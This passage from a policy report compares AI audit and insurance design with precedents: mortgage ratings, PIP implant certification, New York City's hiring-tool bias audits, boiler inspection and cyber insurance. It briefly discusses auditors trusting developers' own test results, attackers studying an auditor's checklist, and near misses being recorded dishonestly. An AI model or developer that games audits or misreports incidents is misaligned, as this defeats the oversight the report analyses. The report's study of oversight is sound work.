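Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulations gave many banks and investment funds reasons to hold highly rated securities, and some funds could hold little else. The companies that issued the securities chose and paid the rating agencies. Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Of those that received it in 2006, 83% were later downgraded.

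The credit rating agencies generally did not check the loan files behind mortgage securities, which could have shown whether borrowers had the incomes they claimed. They relied on information from the issuers, and their models underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. An AI auditor makes a similar mistake if it accepts a developer's own test results or treats a thousand customers of the same model as independent risks.

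Poor models explain part of the failure, but how rating agencies were paid probably mattered too. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This fits the results from Gujarat, although the study was not an experiment.

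A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies required issuers to pay upfront. In 2010, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain new securities, which would have stopped issuers from shopping for ratings. The final law ordered a study first, and regulators never set up the system, so assigning raters remains untested in that market.

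The rating agencies depended on repeat business from a few large banks, much as AI evaluators depend on a few developers. But investors could eventually check the ratings against the number of borrowers who had defaulted, whereas there may never be a similar way to check an estimate of catastrophic risk from AI.

### The certified breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical grade it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that the company had chosen, audited PIP's quality system under European law. Between 1998 and 2008 the certifier visited PIP eight times and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

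Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017). In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not comply (Scottish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*).

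This rule gave certifiers little incentive to look for evidence. But patients could still seek compensation, because the court left certifiers' liability to each country's law, according to *Case Analysis* (2017), a note by the law firm Bristows. In 2021 a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

According to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017), the case heavily influenced the revision of Europe's medical device rules. Certifiers must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of certain products. These changes address what went wrong at PIP, but no trial like Gujarat's has measured how much fraud they prevent.

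A company could mislead an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor in the same way, unless the auditor checked the company's account against records the company has little reason to falsify, such as computing bills. Silicone is easier to check than an AI system because a laboratory can identify it with certainty and an implant does not change after the auditor's visit.

| Remedy | Evidence that it works | Use in AI audits, December 2026 |
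|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central pay and repeat checks together | A randomised trial in Gujarat | Not required by the Illinois Act or SB 813 |
| Bonuses for accuracy | A jump in reported pollution when they began in Gujarat, without randomisation | Not required by either law |
| A ban on payment that depends on the result | No separate test; company can still choose a lenient auditor | In the Illinois Act and SB 813 |
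| Qualifications and the threat of losing certification | Present in Gujarat when 29% of audits gave a false pass | Qualifications in both laws; SB 813 adds designation by the state |
| Payment by investors or other users of the report | Comparisons of credit ratings | Mostly a proposal |
| Unannounced visits and tests of the product | Adopted after PIP, with no trial | Part of the proposed AAL-4 |

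### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first place to require independent audits of commercial AI systems. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit must report the selection-rate ratios described earlier, by sex and race.

Few employers published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Only 11 employers had published both.

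The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same tool does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said it did not apply to them.

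Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. A low impact ratio doesn't violate Local Law 144, but publishing one could help an applicant sue the employer for discrimination. The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

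Other employers avoided the tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). That could protect applicants from a biased tool or leave them with an equally biased recruiter whom nobody audits.

The published audits also had serious gaps. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports 116 audits in 44 reports found by November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. In 83% of the audits, sex or race data was missing for some applicants. If these applicants all belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios could be below the four-fifths mark. That assumption is extreme, but the figure was still 28% when the researchers assumed that these applicants resembled the others. At least one audit used applicant scores from a random number generator.

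The two studies report different figures for how often the tools favoured one group, but both can be true because each audit contains many ratios. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below four-fifths, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. The 13 distinct reports in Wright and colleagues' study averaged about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below four-fifths, about half of such reports would contain at least one.

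The law also left much of the method to auditors. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules don't specify how an auditor should get access to a tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Employers usually rent these tools from vendors, so the employer and its auditor may both be unable to see how they work. A business that rents a frontier model has the same problem.

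Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and cited poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance checks. A summary from the Comptroller's office, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing. A complaint system could hardly work in those cases, because applicants wouldn't know there was a tool to complain about.

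New York City promised improvements after a state audit of its Local Law 144 enforcement, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells the bias audits the law requires, so it would gain from stricter enforcement.

The Illinois Act avoids New York's biggest mistake by defining its scope by computing operations and revenue. A regulator can estimate both, and would notice if one of the few frontier developers failed to publish. Rules for businesses that deploy AI are more likely to repeat New York's experience, because a city can't easily know which employers use which tools. These rules should cover every use of a listed kind of tool, however much weight the business gives it, and require the business to file the audit with the regulator.

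Local Law 144 also shows a risk of requiring companies to report a result without setting a pass mark: they may hide a result that someone could use against them in court. A legislature could require companies to give the regulator their full results in confidence, with only totals published. Applicants would then learn less about individual employers, but regulators would have enough data to judge whether the tools are biased.

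### Boiler inspections

Boiler insurance is the most favourable precedent for having insurers set conditions on cover. Steam boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century, and in 1865 an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,100 people. The following year, engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. It inspected boilers before insuring them and regularly afterwards, and could refuse cover if the owner didn't make repairs.

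The inspectors could test a boiler by tapping its plates with a hammer to find weak spots, or by filling it with cold water at more than its working pressure. A boiler that failed the water test would leak without exploding, because water under pressure stores far less energy than steam does. From 1867 the company also published a magazine, *The Locomotive*, which listed explosions across the country and discussed their causes, so inspectors could learn from boilers that the company had never insured.

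Boiler explosions eventually became much rarer, partly because of insurance, but also because manufacturers adopted better steel and designs and governments set rules. Congress had required inspections of steamboat boilers since 1838. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people, and the state adopted rules for building boilers two years later. Engineers published a national code in 1915.

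Insurers' comparisons of insured and uninsured boilers can't show how many explosions inspections prevented. Careful owners were probably more likely to buy a policy, and insurers could reject the worst boilers, so insured boilers should have exploded less often even if inspections prevented nothing. Still, inspectors could find known causes of explosions and make owners fix them, so inspections very likely prevented some.

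An AI insurer can copy the inspections and the shared record of accidents, but not the pressure test. A boiler that passed would be nearly the same a month later, while the refund vendor's agent could have a new model by then. The agent also faces attackers, which boilers did not, and they could study the auditor's checklist and develop a new method.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurers cover losses from hacking. Like AI insurers, they face changing software and adaptive attackers. For years they relied mainly on questionnaires to assess applicants. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019) examined documents that American insurers had filed with state regulators. Some insurers charged flat rates or based prices mostly on a company's revenue or assets, while others adjusted prices for the company's security practices.

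Insurance questionnaires are useful only if applicants answer them accurately. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an electronics company, to cancel its policy after an attack with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Travelers alleged that the company had claimed to use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks users for a second proof of identity, but had used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, but Travelers had discovered the problem too late to prevent the loss.

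After ransomware losses surged around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, secure backups and software that detects attacks on individual computers. They also cut coverage limits and raised prices. American cyber premiums were 130% higher at the end of 2021 than a year earlier, according to the broker Marsh.

In the United States, claims on stand-alone cyber policies rose from less than half of premiums in 2019 to roughly 70% in 2020, then fell to about 45% in 2022. Insurers can't credit the new controls with all of that improvement, because raising prices also lowers the share. If an insurer pays $70 in claims for every $100 in premiums and then doubles its prices, the share falls to 35% even if hackers do just as much damage. Ransomware payments also fell worldwide in 2022 and rose again in 2023, so part of the improvement may have come from a temporary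 drop in ransomware activity.

Comparisons between policyholders are more informative. Marsh McLennan, Marsh's parent company, matched clients' questionnaires with their claims in *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023). Clients that used automated tools to remove insecure settings were almost six times less likely to have had an incident, while those with MFA were only 1.4 times less likely. The company sells insurance and security advice, and clients that automate their settings may also be careful in other ways, so the tools' effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

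A 2023 Microsoft study found that MFA cut an individual account's risk of takeover by about 99%, a much larger benefit than Marsh McLennan found. Microsoft sells MFA, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because an attacker may need only one unprotected account. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, each with a 1% chance of being taken over in a year. The table shows what happens if MFA cuts that chance to 0.01% and takeovers are independent.

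| Accounts with MFA | Chance of at least one takeover in a year |
|---|---|
| None | Over 99.9% |
| 950 | 45% |
| All 1,000 | 10% |

A company in the middle row could answer "yes" when an insurer asked whether it used MFA. Similarly, the refund vendor could say that a person approves large refunds, even if one forgotten payment route bypassed that approval. Insurers should therefore ask which accounts or payments a control doesn't cover, and test some of them.

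Insurers can also look for weaknesses themselves. Coalition, a cyber insurer, scans the internet for policyholders' exposed systems, so it doesn't have to rely on their answers. In its 2024 claims report, businesses that exposed a common remote-access service to the internet were 2.5 times as likely to make a claim as those that didn't. But Coalition sells security services, which gives it an interest in the result, and some of the difference could arise because businesses that expose the service are also careless in other ways.

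The academic evidence isn't fully independent of insurers either. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies that linked security measures to actual incidents, and found that the most effective measures were reducing the number of exposed systems and installing software fixes promptly. Both authors had positions at Coalition, a cyber insurer. Their conclusion is plausible, but neither their review nor the claims studies can offer a comparison like the one in Gujarat, where chance decided who had to follow the stricter rules.

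Cyber insurance therefore offers decent evidence that some controls are associated with fewer losses, but much weaker evidence that insurers' requirements caused losses to fall. An insurer of AI agents could get better evidence by randomly choosing which new customers must adopt an extra control in their first year. It would need thousands of customers to detect a difference in rare losses, as the earlier calculation for audited vendors showed, so several insurers would probably have to pool their results.

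### How closely AI resembles these cases

| Case | Stable technology | Observable harm | Many similar companies | Fast feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's pollution audits | Yes | Yes, with instruments | Yes | Days |
| Mortgage ratings | No | Only after borrowers defaulted | Many securities, which failed together | Years |
| PIP implants | Yes | Often hidden inside the body | Several manufacturers | Years |
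| New York's hiring tools | Partly | Only with data on all applicants | Yes | Slow |
| Boilers | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Immediate after an explosion |
| Cyber insurance | No | Usually, for ransomware | Yes, but many can suffer together | Days to months |
| Businesses that deploy AI agents | No | Usually, for lost money | Yes, but many can suffer together | Days to months |
| Frontier developers and catastrophic risk | No | Only near misses, so far | No | Perhaps none before a disaster |

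Businesses that deploy AI agents most resemble cyber insurance customers. Their insurers can expect to learn which controls matter, but probably only after some years of costly claims, and they will have to keep learning as models change. They could learn faster by requiring customers to report every improper payment, including those below the deductible. Under a policy with a $100,000 deductible, an insurer might otherwise never hear about twenty frauds of $40,000 each, even though they total $800,000 and could reveal the flaw behind a later $5 million loss.

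No case in the table closely resembles catastrophic risk from frontier developers. Boiler inspectors learned from frequent explosions, but a frontier developer's auditor would have to learn mainly from near misses, which are useful only if the developer records them honestly. The auditor's independence therefore matters even more than it did in Gujarat, where anyone with the right instruments could measure the pollution again.
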